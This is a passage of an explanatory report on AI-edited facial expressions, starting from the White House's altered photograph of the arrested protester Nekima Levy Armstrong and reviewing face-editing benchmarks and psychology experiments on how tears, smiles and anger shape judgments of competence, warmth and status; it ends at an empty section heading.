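# How manipulated emotional expressions change judgments of people in images

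## What is an expression edit, and how easily can AI make one?

An expression edit changes the emotion a real person appears to show in a photograph or video while keeping the person recognisable. It can add or remove tears, lift the corners of a mouth, or make someone look afraid who didn't before. Retouchers have done this by hand for decades, and AI image editors now do it for anyone who can type a request. Psychologists have spent years testing how tears, smiles and angry looks change what viewers think of a person, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Their experiments are the best guide to how these edits affect the people shown.

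One prominent case began on the morning of 22 January 2026, when federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer and former president of the Minneapolis NAACP. Four days earlier she had helped lead a protest during a service at a church in St. Paul, Minnesota, where a local official of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) serves as a pastor. At 10:21 Eastern time Kristi Noem, the US homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest on X in which Levy Armstrong looks calm. At 10:54 the White House posted the same photograph, altered to show her sobbing. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *FACT FOCUS*, an Associated Press fact check, reports these times and shows that both versions come from one photograph, because the badge on the person behind her hangs in the same position and the same lights shine through the curtain.

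The White House's edit gave the protester an open mouth, a wrinkled forehead and streaming tears, according to AFP's *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (Khaleej Times, 2026), which noted that the post carried no disclaimer. The caption, all in capitals, called her a "far-left agitator" arrested for "orchestrating church riots in Minnesota".

By that afternoon the picture had drawn roughly 2.5 million views, according to the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*. When reporters asked about it, the official answer was a post by Kaelan Dorr, a deputy communications director, who did not deny the alteration: "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell, told Huamani (2026), in *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'*, that calling the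 picture a "meme" seemed like an attempt to pass it off as a joke to escape criticism. A Republican consultant in the same article was more sympathetic to the White House, but he conceded that while people who live online would recognise a meme at once, their grandparents might not, because it looks real.

Levy Armstrong's husband had filmed the arrest, and the next day she released the video, which runs for more than seven minutes. She does not appear to cry at any point in it, Brook and Raza (2026) report in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*. She asks the agents to treat her with dignity, and when she asks one of them why he is filming, he tells her, "It's not going to be on Twitter."

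Critics also charged that the White House had darkened her skin. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, stated this as fact. A columnist, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump officials used AI to distort a photo of an anti-ICE activist*, wrote more cautiously that the face appears darker, and Levy Armstrong told her that the exaggerated features and darkened skin belonged to a long tradition of racist caricature. It is unclear whether anyone intended the darkening. AI editors can change skin tone unasked, but *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026), an audit of portrait editors, found that they lightened skin in 62 to 71% of their outputs, and in 72 to 75% when the person in the portrait was Indian or Black. An accidental change by the software would therefore more likely have made her paler. This is only weak evidence of intent, since nobody outside the White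 House knows which tool made the picture, and Google's watermark checker gave contradictory results when The Intercept tested the image for *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026).

The defence lawyer Jeffrey Lichtman, who has handled prominent federal cases, told The Intercept that the picture makes Levy Armstrong "look weak and scared" and that some people may take this for guilt. His guess is plausible, but some viewers may have felt sorry for her instead, and others may have believed her more. Nobody measured what people thought of her before and after they saw the post, so we can't tell from this case alone which of these reactions occurred. The prosecution was still running in November 2026 (Burris, *Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations*).

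### Expression edits and their look-alikes

The White House picture is also a hostile edit, meaning an expression edit that someone makes without the pictured person's consent to lower others' opinion of them. Most expression edits are surely not hostile, such as those a family makes so that everyone is smiling in a reunion photograph. Since the same change can serve either purpose, it is easier to sort edits by how they change the face.

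Tears have attracted the most research. An editor can add them, as in the White House version of the Levy Armstrong picture, or remove them, so that someone who wept while describing an assault seems to have described it dry-eyed. Adding a smile to a defendant in court suggests callousness, and removing one from a candidate makes him look sour. Editors can also change signs of anger and fear, and in practice expressions blend, as sobbing and fright do in the White House version. Signs of frailty, such as drooping eyelids, a slack jaw or a dazed stare, fit the definition slightly less well because exhaustion is not quite an emotion. They still belong here because they are passing looks that a viewer may take for a lasting lack of strength, and an editor can add or remove them. In its comment on the Levy Armstrong picture, EFF asked whether the administration also edits photographs of the president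 to make him look healthier or more awake.

Engineers classify face manipulations by technique, and they disagree about where expression edits belong. *TriDF* (2025), a test for deepfake detection, puts them under attribute manipulation, along with changes to age and hair colour. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026), a survey of face-swapping methods, puts them under reenactment instead, in which software transfers one person's expressions and head movements onto another person's face. The categories in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) allow for both. The technique hardly matters to the person in the picture, since viewers see the same weeping face either way. It matters more which parts of the picture are true, and this is how an expression edit differs from the things people confuse it with.

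| | Is this the person who was there? | Did a camera record the scene? | Did that person make that face? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression edit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Face swap | No | Yes | No, the expression is usually someone else's |
| Wholly generated image | Nobody was there | No | No |
| Unflattering real frame | Yes | Yes | Yes, for an instant |

An expression edit is persuasive because nearly everything in the edited photograph is real. According to *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), a test of image detectors, a local edit can change what a photograph means while leaving most of its pixels intact. In the crying picture, the handcuffs, the agent and the arrest were real. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, contrasted the picture with a video Donald Trump had posted, in which the president dumps feces on protesters from a fighter jet. Farid told the Daily Herald that the video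 was tasteless but, unlike the picture, not designed to deceive.

Of the practices similar to expression editing, choosing an unflattering real frame is the hardest to distinguish from it. Anyone who speaks on camera makes some grotesque faces mid-syllable, and an editor who picks the worst one can mislead the public without altering the image. Other footage of the same moment will show the expression if the frame is real, but not if it was edited in. If Levy Armstrong's face had crumpled for half a second on the way to the car, and the White House had chosen that frame, her husband's video would have shown the same expression, however unfair the choice.

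Darkening her skin was not an expression edit, because it did not change the emotion shown. But it accompanied one, as did a hostile caption and the authority of the White House account. If viewers did think less of her, any of these could have been the cause.

### The experiment with two versions of one face

Psychologists commonly isolate the effect of an expression by preparing two versions of one photograph that are identical except for, say, tears. They randomly assign each of several hundred participants to see one version and rate the person in it on a numbered scale, often from 1 to 7. The researchers then compare the two groups' average ratings.

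The questions vary by study. Perceived competence is how capable viewers rate the person, regardless of actual ability, and perceived warmth is how friendly and well-meaning they rate them. Perceived credibility is how honest and believable they find the person or the person's account. To measure sympathy, researchers usually ask about support intention, the viewer's stated willingness to help or comfort the person shown, which is easier to express than to act on.

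Researchers use two versions of the same face because a crying woman and a different, calm woman would also differ in age, bone structure and clothing, any of which could change the ratings. They assign the versions at random because people otherwise choose what they look at. People who saw the weeping picture on the White House account surely differed in their politics from those who saw the calm one in a newspaper, and comparing their opinions would mostly have measured that difference. Careful researchers also use many faces, so that the result does not depend on one person's features, and show each participant a given face only once, with tears or without.

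Researchers make the two versions by digitally erasing the tears from a photograph of a person who wept, or by adding tears to a face that had none. Photographing the same person twice would not isolate the effect of tears, because someone who has really been crying also has red eyes, blotched skin and a different posture. The manipulation is itself an expression edit, so the researchers don't have to argue, as most laboratory researchers do, that their artificial set-up resembles what people worry about outside the lab. In both cases, viewers take a doctored photograph for a real one.

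The edits tested in experiments only partly match real ones. An experiment that changes only the tears tests a milder edit than the White House's, which also included a gaping mouth and creased forehead. The studies usually show strangers' faces, often without a name or an accusation, whereas viewers may already have an opinion of the person in a hostile edit. Participants also form a judgment because a questionnaire requires one, while someone scrolling past the same face on a phone may form none.

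### How to read an effect size

Different studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results into a common unit, the effect size *d*. It is the difference between the two groups' average ratings, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, which is a measure of how widely individual raters scatter around the average:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

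Suppose viewers of the calm version rate a woman's competence 4.8 out of 7 on average, viewers of the tearful version rate it 4.5, and the standard deviation is 1.5. The gap is 0.3 points, so *d* is 0.2. If the tearful version had averaged 4.05, the gap would be 0.75 points and *d* would be 0.5.

These figures are easier to picture if the ratings follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. With no effect, half of the people who saw the calm version would rate the woman above the average rating of the tearful version. The table gives this share for three effect sizes. It also gives the chance that a randomly chosen viewer of the calm version rates her higher than a randomly chosen viewer of the tearful one, and the number of participants needed per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect with the usual statistical test.

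| *d* | Share of one group above the other's average | Chance that a random member of the higher group gives the higher rating | Participants needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58% | 56% | about 390 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 64% | about 64 |
| 0.8 | 79% | 71% | about 26 |

A *d* of 0.2 is too small for anyone to notice in a single conversation, so whether it matters depends on how many people it affects. Suppose, for illustration, that the White House picture lowered opinions of Levy Armstrong by 0.2. Then about eight in every hundred people would rate her below a middling mark after seeing that picture but above it after seeing the calm photograph. If each of the 2.5 million views came from a different person, that would be about 200,000 people. The true figure would be lower, because one person can account for several views and because many commenters on X said the picture looked manipulated,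 according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*.

The last column explains a good deal about research on tears. An experiment with 30 people in each group has a margin of error of about 0.5 on either side, so a true effect of 0.2 can come out as 0.6, as zero, or as a small effect in the wrong direction. Journals have tended to publish the large estimates. When another team repeats the study with several hundred people, the effect shrinks or disappears, even if the first team did nothing wrong. The value of *d* can also mislead in studies where every participant rates both versions. Some papers divide the gap between the average ratings by the spread of people's *changes* in rating, which is often smaller than the spread of the ratings themselves, so the same gap gives a larger *d*.

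### What AI editors can now do to a face

Making the two versions of an image used to be laborious for researchers, and propagandists needed a skilled retoucher to do it. Earlier AI methods helped but had limitations, which Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) describe in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*. Generative adversarial networks, which learn to make images by competing with a second network trained to detect fakes, could change many features of a face but often gave unstable results. 3D morphable models, which fit an adjustable digital head to the photograph, were stable but could alter only pose and expression. Editors that follow plain-language instructions give stable results and can change almost anything.

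Editing an expression now takes only the skill to write a sentence. The New York Times, as quoted by EFF, asked Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to alter Noem's original photograph and got pictures nearly identical to the White House's. Farid told CBS News that the White House had probably used AI, though he could not tell how. The Times's test makes that uncertainty less important, because anyone with a phone could have made the picture.

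*FED-Bench* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct measurement. It tested 18 editors on 747 photographs of faces, mostly taken from films, with instructions to make the expression angry, disgusted, afraid, happy, neutral, sad or surprised. The score multiplies three marks, for keeping the person and background intact, for producing the requested expression, and for changing the face by the right amount, so an editor that fails badly on any one of them scores near zero. InstructPix2Pix, a well-known 2023 editor, scored 0.004 on one-line instructions. The best recent editor, Qwen-Image-Edit-Plus from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 0.492. The researchers made their reference pictures with another AI editor, Google's Nano Banana, and had people pick the good ones. A perfect score would therefore mean reproducing that editor's version of each expression, so 0.492 does not mean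 that half of the edits failed.

Xue and colleagues also tried long instructions that spelled out the movements of individual facial muscles. The three best editors did slightly worse with those than with a single plain line, so expertise in faces would not have helped someone making a hostile edit. Most editors also overshot, and the top three changed the face by 13 to 37% more than the reference picture did. This is a nuisance for a psychologist who wants a faint look of sadness, but it may not matter to someone who wants to humiliate an opponent. Control over strength is becoming available. *PixelSmile* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an editor with 12 expressions whose intensity the user can turn up or down.

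AI edits can change more than the user requested. Nair and colleagues used six AI editors to make about a million images, editing each photograph four times in a row. Most editors kept more than 70% of the person's measured facial likeness to the end. But the editors also made about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions, with more in images of men, especially dark-skinned men, and of older people. The team tested edits to hair, hats, glasses and head pose but not expressions, because subtle expressions are hard to grade. Still, psychologists who now use these tools to prepare two versions of an image have reason to doubt that editing someone's tears will change only the tears.

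The White House case gives a rough upper limit on how long an edit takes. If its staff started from the picture Noem posted, they had the altered version online, with a caption, 33 minutes later. The software accounts for little of that time. *GenShield* (2026), a paper on detecting and repairing AI images, describes OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 as up to four times as fast as its predecessor. Even small research teams can afford to make edits in large numbers. Nair and colleagues, two of them at a university and one at a start-up, could afford their million images. Xue and colleagues used an automated pipeline to make more than 20,000 pairs of faces with the expression changed, as training material. A campaign could make a weeping version of every opponent for very little money.

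Edits have also become more realistic. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* reported that the alteration was noticeable only when the two pictures were side by side. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), 153 people who knew that some of the images were edited caught only 63.8% of the edited ones, when guessing would have caught half. The editors that Xue and colleagues ranked in March already have successors. In October, *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026), a general test of image editors, covered GPT-Image-2.5 Flare, Nano Banana 2 and Qwen-Image-3.0, so the March scores are better read as a minimum for what an editor can do to a face today.

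## Why do people read character from a passing expression?

A facial expression usually lasts a few seconds, but people use it to judge what someone is like in general. They first recognise an emotion, then work out what the person feels and why, and finally treat that passing state as a sign of lasting character. A viewer of the White House's edited picture sees tears and an open mouth and recognises distress. The handcuffs and the caption suggest that the woman is distressed because she has been caught and dreads what comes next. The viewer can then easily conclude that she is weak or guilty. The edit falsifies only the first step, and the viewer goes through the other two just as they would with a real photograph.

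The emotion people see in a face depends partly on the person's gender. In *Model gender influences emotion categorization*, 84 adults judged faces that ranged from neutral to angry, and they needed to see less anger to call a woman's face "upset" than a man's. They were still more likely to see anger in women after feedback on their answers. Gender may also affect whether people take the emotion as a sign of character. *Leading with their hearts* (Brescoll, 2016) reviews experiments in which people explained a woman's emotion by her personality and a man's by his circumstances. In one, participants tended to say that a woman got angry because "She is just an angry person", but blamed the situation when a man did. If that is right, an edit that adds anger would do more lasting damage to a woman's reputation than to a man's. But participants in these experiments only explained an emotion,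 and the researchers did not measure what they thought of the person later.

Tiedens (2001), in *Anger and Advancement Versus Sadness and Subjugation*, reports earlier findings that sad people seem weak, submissive and incompetent but also warm and likable, while angry people seem strong and competent but cold. Tiedens suggests that viewers rarely question these impressions because they think of emotions as spontaneous. They therefore don't suspect a motive, as they might if someone announced that he was tough. Viewers extend the same trust to an edited expression, where the motive to suspect is the editor's.

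### Two explanations

One explanation is emotion overgeneralisation, the tendency to read a momentary expression, or a face that resembles one, as a lasting trait. Leslie Zebrowitz, a psychologist at Brandeis University, argues that reading emotions quickly is so useful that people do it too readily. They react even to faces that only look a bit like angry ones, because a false alarm does little harm and missing real anger may get them hurt.

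In *Structural resemblance to emotional expressions predicts evaluation of emotionally neutral faces*, Said, Sebe and Todorov (2009) had participants rate the personalities of people whose faces showed no emotion. A computer program trained to detect expressions then measured how closely each face resembled each emotion. Faces that people rated favourably tended to resemble happy ones, and faces that looked threatening tended to resemble angry ones. In *Facial resemblance to emotions*, Zebrowitz, Kikuchi and Fellous (2010) found that such resemblances affected impressions even after they allowed for how attractive or babyish each face was. If a slight resemblance can change ratings, a full expression added by an editor ought to change them more.

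The social psychologist Gerben van Kleef offers a different explanation in *How emotions regulate social life* (2009). In his emotions-as-social-information model, observers use an expression to infer what the other person thinks, wants or will do next. They also react to it emotionally. If a seller gets angry while haggling, for example, the buyer may infer that he won't go any lower and so accept his price, or the buyer may get angry too and walk out. Van Kleef argues that inference matters more when observers are willing and able to think carefully, and that the outcome also depends on the relationship between the two people and on whether the emotion seems appropriate.

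The two explanations are compatible, and both may be partly right. But they lead to different predictions:

| Situation | Emotion overgeneralisation | Emotions as social information |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral face that happens to resemble an angry one | It looks hostile | No prediction, since the person is expressing nothing |
| The same angry face under two different captions | Much the same impression | Different impressions, depending on whether the anger seems justified |
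| A tired or distracted viewer | Much the same impression as anyone else's | The viewer's own emotional reaction counts for more than reasoning |
| A viewer who learns that the expression was fake | The impression mostly persists | The reasoned part should go, but the emotional reaction may stay |

The last row is an extrapolation, since neither Zebrowitz nor Van Kleef was writing about edited photographs. That row matters a good deal for whether labels can undo the harm.

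### How fast impressions form, and how much they vary

People form impressions of faces very quickly. Willis and Todorov (2006), in *First Impressions*, showed people unfamiliar faces for a tenth of a second, half a second or a full second, and asked them to judge traits such as trustworthiness and competence. The judgments after a tenth of a second closely matched those of other people who had no time limit. Extra time mainly made people more confident. This favours emotion overgeneralisation, because a tenth of a second leaves little time to reason about why someone is upset. A person who scrolls past a face edited to look hostile has probably also seen it for long enough to form an impression.

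These quick impressions depend heavily on the photograph. In *Variability in photos of the same face*, Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011) asked British participants to sort 40 photographs of two Dutch celebrities into one pile per person. Participants who didn't know the celebrities typically made seven or eight piles, while Dutch participants who knew the faces made two. In another experiment, attractiveness ratings varied more between photographs of one person than between different people. The photographs came from the internet, so they differed in lighting, angle and age as well as expression.

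In *Misleading First Impressions*, Todorov and Porter (2014) also found that character ratings of different photographs of one person varied about as much as ratings of different people, and for some traits more. Participants preferred different photographs of the same person for a dating profile than for a political campaign. Deliberately chosen photographs biased other people's impressions even when shown for only 40 milliseconds.

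Strangers' ratings of a person change with the photograph, which is why an unflattering real frame can do so much harm. An expression edit lets a propagandist show someone with an expression that may not be in any archive, at the moment he wants, such as an arrest. An effect of 0.2 from added tears is well within the ordinary variation between photographs. But that variation is partly luck and can raise or lower ratings, while a hostile edit always lowers them.

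### Smiles

Reis, Wilson and colleagues (1990), in *What is smiling is beautiful and good*, found that people rated smiling faces as more attractive, sincere, sociable and competent than unsmiling ones, but also as less independent. The effect also depends on the type of smile. Senior, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Winners and losers*, distinguish reward smiles, the broad smiles people show when they enjoy something, from affiliative smiles, which are more controlled and signal friendliness. They cite work in which reward smiles raised trust.

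Smiles can also affect what people do. In *Facial dynamics as indicators of trustworthiness and cooperative behavior*, Krumhuber, Manstead and colleagues (2007) had participants play a game in which they could gain or lose money by trusting another player. Before the game, participants saw realistic animations of the other players' faces, each under six seconds long, and the researchers varied how the faces moved. These movements changed how trustworthy the other players seemed, which in turn affected whom participants chose to play with and whether they cooperated.

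The benefit of smiling varies by culture. In *Be Careful Where You Smile*, Krys, Vauclair and colleagues (2016) asked more than 5,000 people in 44 cultures to rate photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces. People rated the smiling faces as more intelligent in 18 of the cultures and less intelligent in six, including Japan, India and Iran. Smiling faces tended to seem less intelligent in societies where people tolerate more uncertainty and rely less on fixed rules. Smiling also did less to make someone seem honest in more corrupt societies. Emotion overgeneralisation does not explain why the same smile would make someone look more intelligent in Germany and less intelligent in Japan. The difference makes more sense if viewers ask themselves why someone is smiling, because people in different places may expect different answers.

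These findings make it harder to list harmless edits. Adding a smile to a holiday photograph is usually the safest expression edit, but it may not help the person pictured if the viewers are in Tehran.

### Anger, sadness and status

Research on anger concentrates on status, meaning how much power, rank and pay people think someone deserves. Tiedens ran the best-known studies, which compare anger with sadness. In February 1999, while the US Senate was deciding whether to remove Bill Clinton from office, she showed 54 students one of two short clips from his testimony about his relationship with Monica Lewinsky. He looked angry in one and hung his head and looked away in the other. Students who saw the angry clip supported him more (*d* of about 0.74, calculated from her figures), though afterwards the students said that sadness would have served him better. But Clinton's words also differed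 between the clips, since he attacked opposing lawyers in the angry one and admitted that the relationship had been wrong in the sad one.

For a fairer comparison, Tiedens had an actor deliver the same speech about terrorism twice, once angrily and once sadly. Among 76 students, those who saw the angry version rated their likelihood of voting for him at 5.0 out of 11, and those who saw the sad version rated it at 3.7, again a *d* of about 0.74. They thought the angry speaker more competent and less likable, and the gap in perceived competence accounted for the gap in support. This is her closest match to an expression edit, but the actor's voice changed along with his face. The assignment also wasn't fully random, because each class saw only one version.

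The pattern was more mixed in a job interview. Tiedens showed 91 business students a video of an applicant explaining how he and a colleague had lost an important client. In two otherwise identical versions, he said either that this had made him angry or that he had felt sad and guilty. The students suggested a salary of $53,700 for the angry man and $41,330 for the sad one, but 38% would have hired the sad applicant and only 19% the angry one. Tiedens wonders whether anger helps only people who already belong to a group. She also found that employees at a software company whose colleagues described them as often angry earned more and had more promotions. However, only 24 people took part, and being promoted may make people freer to show anger.

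Emotion overgeneralisation predicts that an angry man will look threatening, but not obviously that he will look good at his job. Reasoning about causes would explain the second impression better, and Tiedens has some direct evidence for this explanation. She asked 125 other people to read the story of the lost client, with the applicant feeling angry, sad or guilty, and to rate his responsibility for the loss on a seven-point scale. The angry applicant averaged 2.95, and the sad and guilty applicants about 3.6. People seem to have assumed that a man who is angry about a failure did not cause it.

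These studies all had small samples and no neutral condition, so we can't tell from them whether anger raises status or sadness lowers it. Porat and Paluck (2024) addressed both problems in *Anger at work*, running four experiments with 3,852 people in total and registering their hypotheses and analyses in advance. In the first, participants read about a colleague who objects when someone opens a laptop in a meeting. They thought the colleague deserved less status when angry (5.58 out of 11) than when sad (6.37), a difference (*d* of about 0.35) in the opposite direction from Tiedens's result. They also assumed that the angry colleague already held a somewhat higher position, so they saw anger as a sign of power without thinking that showing it earned someone more power.

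The second experiment added a colleague who showed no emotion. People again rated the angry colleague lowest, and they rated the sad one as highly as the unemotional one. This gives some reason to doubt that sadness by itself lowers people's opinion of someone, though the sad colleague only made a quiet remark in a meeting, which is much milder than sobbing. The other two experiments used Tiedens's interview story. Anger neither helped nor hurt the applicant when a colleague had caused the loss by stopping for a personal errand, but it lowered the applicant's status when the cause was traffic.

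Porat and Paluck write that people consistently saw angry workers as less competent, which overstates their results. They report competence ratings for only two of the experiments, and one found no difference. Still, their samples were about ten times as large as Tiedens's, and I expect her status effect to be much smaller than 0.74, if it exists at all.

The only real advantage of Tiedens's experiments over Porat and Paluck's is that participants saw and heard the emotion instead of reading a description of it.

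In both sets of studies, viewers seem to have cared whether the anger fitted its cause. Anger over a laptop counted against the angry person, but anger at a colleague's costly mistake did not. Porat and Paluck also cite later work in which mild anger raised status and intense anger did not. An edited image meant to hurt an opponent would therefore work best if it showed intense anger and cropped out the cause. AI editors make intense anger easy to add, since the best ones in *FED-Bench* tended to exaggerate the expressions they were asked for.

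### Angry women

Tiedens's applicant and politicians were all men. *Can an Angry Woman Get Ahead* (Brescoll and Uhlmann, 2008) used a similar interview with male and female applicants. Participants offered almost $38,000 to the angry man, about $23,500 to the angry woman, and about $30,000 to both the sad man and the sad woman. In a second experiment, 180 people watched applicants who were either trainees or senior executives and who showed either anger or no emotion. Participants offered women at both ranks less pay if they showed anger, and described the angry women as out of control.

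The third experiment, with 133 people, gave some of the angry applicants a good reason for their anger, and this removed the penalty for women. The result fits the idea that people attribute a woman's anger to her character unless something else explains it. It also suggests that when an image is edited to make a woman look angry, the missing context can harm judgments of her as much as the expression does, because a picture rarely shows what she is angry about.

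Attempts to replicate the finding that anger lowers women's status have had mixed results. Marshburn and colleagues (2020), in *Workplace Anger Costs Women Irrespective of Race*, found the penalty for women of several races, even when participants considered the woman highly competent. McCormick-Huhn and Shields (2021), in *Favorable Evaluations of Black and White Women's Workplace Anger*, found that angry women received more status than angry men. Porat and Paluck found no difference between men and women in their first three experiments. In the fourth, anger lowered men's status more than women's. Angry men averaged 5.89 for deserved status and sad men 6.61, compared with 6.45 and 6.65 for women. Porat and Paluck also point to unpublished work that failed to reproduce the original result, as one would expect if journals had mostly published the successes.

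Anger may still hurt women in other ways. Pacific Standard's *Anger Reduces Women's Ability to Influence Others* describes a mock-jury experiment in which participants found that one juror disagreed with everyone else. Participants began to doubt their own verdict when that juror was an angry man, but became surer of it when the juror was an angry woman. This experiment measured persuasion, so it doesn't support the claim about status. The evidence does not support a confident prediction that editing anger into an image would hurt a woman more than a man.

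### Changing smiles during a live conversation

In nearly all of these studies, people judge strangers they will never meet, which leaves open whether a false expression still matters once two people have talked. Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction* by secretly altering faces during real speed dates.

The participants were 31 single heterosexual people, 15 men and 16 women, with an average age of 22. Each had four four-minute video dates and could talk about anything. Software tracked each person's face and raised or lowered the corners of the mouth in real time, by an amount the experimenter had set to be subtle but visible. Participants saw their date's altered face but never their own. The 60 dates covered four conditions. The software increased both people's smiles, decreased both, or increased one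 and decreased the other, with each person in either role. Each participant experienced all four conditions, with a different partner each time.

Before each date, participants looked at a photograph of the other person and rated on a seven-point scale how much they expected to want another meeting, how much the other person would want one, and how pleasant the conversation would be. They answered the same questions afterwards, and the team analysed how the ratings changed.

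When the software increased a person's smile, their date was more convinced that this person liked them. The team had predicted that the date would also be more attracted to that person, but this result was only borderline (p = 0.05). Participants were clearly most attracted to each other when the software increased both smiles, with a difference of more than 0.55 in *d* from the mismatched conditions. That figure comes from comparing each person with themselves, so it isn't directly comparable with Tiedens's. Conversations also seemed better when the alterations matched, even when both people appeared to smile less.

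Participants' ratings depended on changes to their own faces, even though they couldn't see those changes. Presumably the other person saw a warmer or cooler face and behaved accordingly. The team looked for signs that participants copied the altered smiles and found none. However, men spoke differently to women whose smiles the software had increased. The resonances of the men's voices shifted in a way that can make a voice sound brighter, so part of the effect may have come through the voice. Editing someone's expression during a conversation can therefore change how people treat them, and they will notice the treatment without knowing the reason.

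Participants showed no awareness of the edits when the team asked them afterwards about the picture quality and whether the call had given a fair impression of each person. They still showed none when told that software had altered the smiles of some people's dates and asked whether theirs had been among them. Their ratings of how much each person smiled also showed no statistically significant difference between the increased and decreased smiles. They apparently drew conclusions from a difference they couldn't report, which is closer to the fast, unreasoned process of emotion overgeneralisation than to deliberate inference.

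With 31 participants and about 15 dates per condition, the sizes of these effects are unreliable, and the complicated result on attraction needs repeating with a larger group. The smaller finding, that people felt better liked by someone whose smile the software had increased, is simpler and is consistent with the research on photographs. It also came after four minutes of real conversation, so other information about a person does not necessarily cancel the effect of a false expression.

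The alteration was far gentler than the White House's, and participants had agreed to join an experiment and were told of the change at the end. The University of Glasgow's *AI facial filters have the ability to change who we find attractive* (2024) compares the software to the filters on Instagram and TikTok, but it was realistic enough to go unnoticed. People normally apply those filters to themselves. Here an outsider controlled how two other people saw each other, which Arias-Sarah and colleagues call the "most dystopic scenario" for the technology.

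## Do crying and other signs of weakness make a person look less competent?

People who edit a photograph to humiliate an opponent usually want the opponent to look weak, and adding tears is the obvious way to do it. The edit works best if crying makes a person look less competent. Psychologists thought they had shown this in 2017, but when they tested more faces, the effect mostly disappeared, though it remained strong for a few.

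### Portraits with the tears erased

Psychologists in the Netherlands picked 20 portraits of people with moist eyes or a tear on the cheek, and digitally erased the tears to make a second version of each. The photographer Marco Anelli had taken the portraits in 2010 at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, where visitors sat opposite the performance artist Marina Abramović and some of them wept.

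Van de Ven, Meijs and Vingerhoets (2017), in *What emotional tears convey*, used these pairs in three experiments with 1,042 people. They expected tears to make a person look warmer but less competent. A person who weeps seems friendly and unthreatening but also helpless, and observers may assume that the person is helpless in general.

In the first experiment, 172 Dutch students rated ten of the sitters, each with and without tears, on scales from 0 to 6. Tears raised average warmth from 3.28 to 3.87 and lowered average competence from 3.68 to 3.39. The paper reports a *d* of 0.47 for the drop in competence, calculated by dividing by the spread of people's changes in rating. The ordinary formula gives 0.27.

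Students who saw both versions of a face may have exaggerated the difference between them, so in the second experiment each of 653 Americans saw a single picture, of one man or one woman, with or without tears. Tears lowered ratings of competence from 3.74 to 3.37 (*d* = 0.32). In the third experiment, 217 Dutch students imagined arriving at work and meeting the woman from the second experiment. Tears lowered ratings of her competence from 2.96 to 2.36 (*d* = 0.60). Students who saw her in tears were also less willing to work with her on an important project that afternoon, but more willing to ask whether she needed help.

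### Twenty faces instead of two

Janis Zickfeld and Thomas Schubert repeated the work with 561 people in the United States and Norway, using all 20 pairs of portraits. Each participant rated six portraits, either all with tears or all without. Tears again made people look warmer but barely changed their perceived competence, which fell by 0.01 among the Americans and 0.09 among the Norwegians. Neither drop was statistically significant.

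The two teams then worked together to find out why they disagreed. In *Are Tearful Individuals Perceived as Less Competent?*, Zickfeld, van de Ven and colleagues (2019) preregistered a series of experiments in which each result would determine whether they ran the next one and what they concluded. If the effect did not appear with the original two faces, they would call it a false positive and stop. If it did, they would test all 20 faces. If it appeared again, they would check whether Zickfeld and Schubert had weakened it by also asking how moved each person seemed, which might have suggested happier reasons for crying.

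At the first step, 531 Americans each rated the original man or woman. The effect was stronger than before, with tears lowering average competence ratings from 3.68 to 3.15 (*d* = 0.43). At the second step, 471 other Americans each rated six of the 20 sitters, and competence averaged 3.57 without tears and 3.48 with them (*d* = 0.07). The team had decided beforehand that an effect smaller than 0.3 would not be meaningful. A statistical test confirmed that this one was smaller, so they stopped there, as their plan required.

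Sorting all the experiments by the number of faces makes the pattern easy to see:

| Experiment | Faces | Drop in perceived competence with tears (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, third experiment | 1 | 0.60 |
| Original, second experiment | 2 | 0.31 |
| Joint, first step | 2 | 0.43 |
| Original, first experiment | 10 | 0.27 |
| Replication, United States | 20 | 0.01 |
| Replication, Norway | 20 | 0.09 |
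| Unpublished Norwegian study | 20 | 0.09 |
| Joint, second step | 20 | 0.07 |

Pooling the three original experiments gives an effect of −0.32 (the paper also gives this figure as −0.35), meaning that tears made people look less competent. Adding the two failed replications and the unpublished study shrinks the effect to −0.21, and adding the two joint experiments doesn't change it. This average is a poor summary, because no experiment found a drop between 0.1 and 0.25. The drops were 0.27 to 0.60 in experiments with ten faces or fewer, and less than 0.1 in those with 20. Whether an experiment used all 20 faces accounted for about 95% of the variation in results beyond what chance would produce.

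### Why a few faces can mislead

The faces in an experiment are a sample, just as the participants are. An experiment with 531 participants and two faces measures the effect precisely for those two people but provides little evidence about anyone else. Suppose that tears lower perceived competence by 0.07 on average, but that the effect varies from face to face with a standard deviation of 0.3. About one in seven experiments with two randomly chosen faces would then show a drop of 0.3 or more, however many people took part, but almost no experiment with 20 faces would. Repeating a two-face experiment with new participants wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same faces would produce the same result. This is probably what happened at the first step of the decision tree.

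It is unclear why tears lower perceived competence more for some faces than for others. Tears were easier to see in some portraits, but they were visible enough in the full set to change ratings of warmth and sadness.

The choice of faces may not be the whole explanation either. When Zickfeld and colleagues looked only at the ten sitters from the first experiment, the new data still showed no significant drop in competence. The experiments with 20 faces also had participants rate several in a row, and they may have noticed tears less after seeing a few crying faces. The team couldn't check this because a technical fault lost the order in which participants saw the pictures. The Dutch students in the first experiment rated 20 pictures in a row and still judged the tearful people less competent, which counts against the idea. But they could compare both versions of each face, which may have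 kept the tears noticeable. The possible effect of seeing several faces in a row matters here because people usually see a hostile edit on its own.

### Tears with and without a reason

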